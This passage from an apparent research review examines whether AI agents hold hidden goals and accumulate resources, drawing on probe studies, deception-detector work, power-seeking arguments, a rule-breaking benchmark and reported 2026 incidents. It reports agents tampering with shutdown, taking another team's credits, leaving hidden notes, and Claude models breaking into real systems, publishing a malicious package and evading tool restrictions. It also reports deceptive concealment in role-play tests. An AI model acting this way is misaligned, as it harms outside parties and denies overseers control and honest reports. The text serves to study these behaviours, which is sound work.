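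Judged by its behavior, the model pursued the goal well in small, open mazes and less well in large or crowded ones. It also moved toward objects that only looked like goals. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. An observer who saw only those moves might have thought that its goal was to collect keys. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

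They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The best probes identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly, and they usually placed the model and its goal near their true positions but not exactly on them. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze as the model seemed to represent it. An observer who relied on behavior would have counted all these moves as signs that the model was not pursuing the goal, when it may have been pursuing it with an inaccurate representation of the maze.

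The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. In an open area, two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal, so some wrong moves will look correct by chance on a slightly wrong map. Across all moves, the real maze predicted the model's choices slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87 percent versus 82.5 percent). A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. The researchers could change the model's moves by editing its activations, but only when they edited every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

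Arghal and colleagues also found that the probes read the map less accurately after the model had reasoned, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 percent. Accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent, while plans of five or more moves became harder to read from the activations. A distant goal may therefore be easier to detect before a model settles on its next step.

The maze study does not test a shared path or imitation, because the researchers supplied the goal and the model had no reason to hide it. Finding where a model places a goal square is also easier than finding what it would do with its resources in ten years. The second requires a probe for something the model is not yet acting on, and researchers usually train probes on examples whose answers they already know.

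The causal evidence on graders is stronger. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them for reward, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This shows that the model used the representation, but it doesn't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

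### Does the goal belong to the model?

Testing whether a probe detects hidden goals requires examples of models that certainly have them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that no one has enough such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something, and distinguishes it from simpler kinds. A stick insect fools birds without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, even if it has no idea what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player is trying to influence what the opponent thinks.

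The agent that walks into lava on a trigger could well be like the dog, and so could the language models that researchers train to misbehave after a certain phrase. A detector that works on such models might miss one that is more like the poker player. To tell the two kinds apart, researchers have to find out what a model would do if it believed something else about its audience, and that requires knowing what it believes now.

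Smith and colleagues examined a well-known honesty test in which the model plays a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote the scene like a novel and even described its own posture. When the researchers asked what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. If the model knew it was writing fiction, it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. In another case, a prompt telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, seemed to change what it believed about itself, so its false answers may have been sincere.

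Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, extends the argument with experiments on two models with public parameters, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the simplest experiment, he asked a model to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so no run could contain a secret choice that differed from the others. When he later asked what the choice had been, the model named an option anyway, and its answer varied between runs. A model's later account of its aim is therefore poor evidence that it had that aim earlier.

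He also ran a test for imitation. The model plays a trading program that has acted on inside information and must report to a manager, who in one condition already knows about the tip. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The models were thus responding to whether they could mislead the manager, which a fixed habit of giving false answers would not explain. But the effect depended heavily on how he phrased the question. For Gemma, it was 59 points with one kind of wording and 8 with another.

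The goal behind the concealment was less clear. Shkolnikov told the models that the trading program's objective was to maximize returns. If they had adopted this objective, they should have become more honest when concealment cost money. Instead, both became slightly more inclined to conceal, by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. He treats this result as exploratory because the models did not reliably register the payoffs. In another experiment, he gave the models an objective and a reason to hide the tip. Adding an explicit instruction to hide it raised their preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

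Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive objective that belongs to the model itself. In each case, the objective could have come from the prompt, the training data or the program that runs the model. It is hard to see what could meet this standard, since everything a language model does comes from its training and its input. People also learn goals from others, and that does not make a person with a harmful goal harmless.

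Whether a goal lasts matters more than where it came from for predicting what an agent will do at its horizon. A goal learned from training data could still determine how a model spends its resources, but a goal that exists only in one prompt disappears with that prompt, and the next user may supply a different one. As a partial test, Shkolnikov suggests removing the program that keeps a model working and seeing whether it continues. If it stops, the persistence came from the program. Continuing proves little on its own, because a language model produces text until it generates a signal to stop, whether or not it has a goal.

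## Benchmarks and incidents: do current AI agents accumulate?

The turnpike argument applies to an agent with a lasting goal only if the agent also has an accumulation phase. Philosophers disagree about whether to expect such a phase in AI systems. Most evidence from current systems comes from single tasks, which give an agent little chance to save anything for later.

### The dispute over power-seeking

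Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Extra money or computing power might widen that range in every direction, which would let the agent improve its odds of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Tarsney proves that any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers a position that widens its range in this way, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

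The prediction often fails when a choice involves trade-offs, as most real choices do. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, which leaves the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where the chance of getting it is 25 percent instead of 11 percent. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal can't say which position it will choose.

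The trade-off disappears for an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Even these agents may not seek it. Suppose an agent can expect 30 percent of its best possible result without seeking such power, and nothing if it tries and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. If it can expect 90 percent without trying, its chance of success must be above 90 percent.

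This raises a difficulty for the turnpike argument, which is about agents that are still weak. A weak agent that takes more computing power than its task needs may lose its users' trust. Tarsney's results support a firm prediction only when an agent can gain all-purpose resources while giving up almost nothing, so they predict little about this trade-off.

The argument for catastrophic risk requires agents that would pursue useful means far enough to permanently disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad doubts this and uses himself as an example. He has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

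He accepts that training may give AI systems slightly wrong goals. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. He also doubts that capable language models would pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. When he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

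A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do while working on a task. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Price-fixing falls far short of disempowering humanity, though, so the example weakens Thorstad's evidence more than it weakens his conclusion.

Thorstad also criticizes the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which count how many reward functions favor keeping options open. He adds a "Dreamland" to one of their environments, a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there, so developers could make an AI safe by offering it enough of these states. Replying that a real agent would see the states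 as much the same means giving up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. Thorstad also argues that the count tells us little about a trained agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he could not easily have become a criminal just because many crimes are possible.

The best reply is that Tarsney's result about all-purpose resources holds for every agent that cares which outcome occurs and has no objection to the means, so it doesn't depend on counting goals. Tarsney notes that the result would not hold for an agent with a strong aversion to seeking power, and he doesn't argue that the goals of actual AI systems are anything like random.

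The turnpike argument also rests on a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. An agent could gather resources in moderation, with no wish to harm anyone, and still leave observers unsure what it wanted them for. But his bank example raises a different problem for it. Agents with different scruples gather money in different ways, and planners share a turnpike only if they have the same preferences about what happens along the way. An observer could therefore learn something about an agent's goals from the opportunities it turns down.

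### Shortcuts in short tasks

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether AI agents break rules to gain resources or avoid shutdown when nobody suggests it. Its seven tasks resemble office work on a computer, and each has an official procedure and a shortcut the agent can discover for itself. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit an analysis before its machine shuts down for good, and it can tamper with the shutdown.

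Ten models ran every task under eight conditions, three times each, for 168 samples per model and 1,680 in all. The agents took a shortcut in 86 samples, or 5.1 percent. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3 percent of its samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent. The other eight models together did so in 2.2 percent of theirs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did.

The conditions differed in what the agent stood to gain and what the rules allowed. Each covers 210 samples, and the counts below follow from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report:

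| Condition | Samples with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure can't succeed | 37 |

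When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it helped and once if it didn't, so they probably took it because it was useful. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. Monitoring didn't reduce the number of shortcuts either. An agent that was imitating a rule-abiding one should behave better when it knows someone is watching, but with only four and six cases, this comparison can't rule out imitation.

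The shortcuts seem to have been useful only for the assigned task. A review of the 86 cases, done largely by other AI models, found that the agent was trying to complete its task in 83 of them. In 74 of those, it had tried the official procedure first. When the official procedure left the team 500 credits short, one model, GLM-5.1, took exactly 500 credits from another team. An agent building up a reserve would have had a reason to take more. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

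A small follow-up with the two Gemini models supports the same conclusion. On three tasks whose official procedure couldn't succeed, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they could instead file a report that counted as completing the task, the number fell to 4. An agent that wanted the resources for later would still have had the same reason to take the shortcut after filing the report.

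Only one task gave agents a way to secretly carry something forward. The agent answers support tickets and is supposed to pass information to the next shift through an approved queue, but it can leave hidden notes for future sessions. This task and three others together account for 13 shortcuts in 960 samples. In at least one case from the support task, the agent shut down a background program rather than leaving hidden notes. An agent might also leave hidden notes only to help answer the next day's tickets, so the notes alone would not show that it had a separate goal.

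Most of the shortcuts, 73 in 720 samples, came from three tasks: the one about cloud credits, the one about the machine's shutdown, and one in which the agent could override a maintenance pause. The low overall rate therefore depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose. The benchmark also gives an agent at most half an hour of working time per task and no lasting memory, so it can detect an agent that grabs resources but could easily miss one that saves them slowly.

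### Running a business to a deadline

Simulated businesses last much longer, and their end date can serve as a horizon. In an early test, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model ran a single vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine, and wrote that it was closing the business. Its mistake about deliveries caused an abrupt change in behavior that could be mistaken for a final stretch.

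Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, gave newer models a larger business with a known end date. Each agent starts with 40,000 yuan and manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. It chooses among 1,372 products, sets prices, orders stock and pays 35 yuan for each visit to refill a machine. Its instructions are to finish with the highest possible net assets, defined as cash plus all unexpired stock valued at cost.

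Under that scoring, an agent has little reason to change its behavior near the end. It doesn't have to sell off its stock, because an unsold drink that cost 5 yuan still adds 5 yuan to the total. The main difference is that a late refill has fewer days to pay for itself. If each sale brings 3 yuan in profit, a visit on the last day is worthwhile only if it leads to at least 12 extra sales.

In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45. This isn't evidence of a final stretch, because the comparison stops two weeks before the end and, in at least one model's runs, rising storage and visit costs offset most of the extra profit. One agent running on the model Kimi K3 was still buying surplus stock on day 169. It ordered 80 more units of a product that hadn't sold for weeks, although it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. Shi and colleagues present this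 as poor planning, and it may well be, but the order cost the agent only about 20 yuan in rent because the new units could not expire before the run ended on day 180.

The agents do accumulate wealth, but only because their instructions make it their final goal. The test therefore can't show whether agents with other goals would gather wealth as a means to those goals.

The results do show that agents with the same goal can behave very differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines empty on 25 percent of the days it could have sold from them, compared with under 2 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, finished with an average of about 309,000 yuan. A simple inventory rule earned about 211,000, and the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. Most of the models fell so far short of the best result that turnpike theorems barely constrain how they behave.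 An observer who assumed that these agents were all planning well might have concluded that they had different goals.

With a small change, researchers could use such a business to test the theory. They could give copies of one model different targets for the last day, such as the most cash or the fullest shelves, and see when their decisions began to differ. They could also count unsold stock as worthless at the end. Deliveries normally take three days, so an agent that planned ahead would then stop ordering before the last three days, and much earlier for products that sell slowly. An agent that kept ordering as usual would be ignoring its horizon.

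### The incidents of 2026

Real incidents are less controlled than benchmarks, but they show what agents do when their actions have consequences outside a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. In each case, the model was doing a security exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

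In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a real company's database. Along the way, it needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy the number. When that failed, it found a free email service and continued.

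This is resource acquisition of the kind that instrumental convergence predicts, but it doesn't look like saving. The model sought money for one step of its task and turned to something else when it found a free way to take that step. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to escape oversight. It attributes the incidents to recklessness (the models kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm) and biased reasoning (they interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue).

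Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had given a milder account in July. It attributed the models' attacks on real targets to their belief that everything was simulated, which they had repeatedly stated in their reasoning. By September, the company had concluded that it had relied too heavily on these statements.

Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments in which it restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited the evidence in front of them. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unmistakable, when it stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often after Anthropic added clues that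 nobody had authorized the attack. The models looked alike in the original runs because both attacked real systems, but the experiments showed that different evidence might stop each one.

These experiments show how much weight a model gives to finishing its task compared with avoiding harm or respecting limits, but not what it would do with resources it could keep. A model with a distant goal might also have worked hard at the exercise, so the absence of any other visible goal is weak evidence that none exists. The recklessness is somewhat better evidence that the model wasn't patiently hiding such a goal, since a model doing so would have had a lot to lose by attacking real companies while its developer watched. But it might have done the same if it sincerely thought it was in a simulation where attacks were expected.

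Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases from more ordinary work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. In most cases, it worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal effects. As with the benchmark shortcuts, Claude used the access it gained for its task.

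Some reports fit this pattern less well. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes an Anthropic report that describes Claude Opus 4.6 as aggressively acquiring authentication tokens during internal use. These tokens work like temporary keys, and an agent could reuse some of them in later tasks, but the quoted passage doesn't mention Claude doing so. Anthropic has also published case studies in which models acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, such as by protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. Such a model has an aim beyond its task, but it doesn't necessarily gather resources to achieve it.

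The search method also affects which incidents people find. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This was a reasonable way to look for more break-ins, but it could easily have missed an agent that quietly kept a little spare computing time after each job on an internal system, because no single transcript would have looked alarming.

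### What an accumulation phase would look like

A deployed system has an accumulation phase if it carries over more resources from one task to the next than any current task needs. Suppose a coding agent does 200 jobs that each take 10 hours of computing time, and it asks for 12 hours each time. A careful planner might ask for the same margin, so the request is weak evidence of accumulation. But if the agent keeps the unused time for later instead of giving it back, it ends up with 400 hours that no job required.

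An evaluator would therefore have to track an agent's resources across tasks, including money, accounts, access rights, stored files and running programs. Nothing in the benchmark or the incident reports clearly shows an agent building a reserve and carrying it into unrelated work, except possibly the hidden notes in the support task. The agents otherwise took what they needed for the task they were doing.

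An agent's surplus could still be growing because it forgets to shut down servers it has started. To check, the evaluator could convince the agent that it will lose everything it holds when the current job ends. An agent that was saving the servers for later would then have no reason to keep them, but a forgetful one would go on leaving them running. An agent that values having resources for their own sake might also keep them until the last moment. The test works only if the agent believes what the evaluator tells it and responds honestly.

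The standard doesn't work for an agent whose job is to accumulate, such as the pension manager or the owner of a simulated vending business, because every gain is part of the task. An evaluator has to rely on side decisions instead. If developers give an agent a permanent notebook and tell it to keep useful notes, only what it stores beyond those instructions would count.

Trust is the hardest resource to measure. Developers tend to give more access and longer assignments to models that do their work well, so a model could gain a lot of influence without taking more than its task required.
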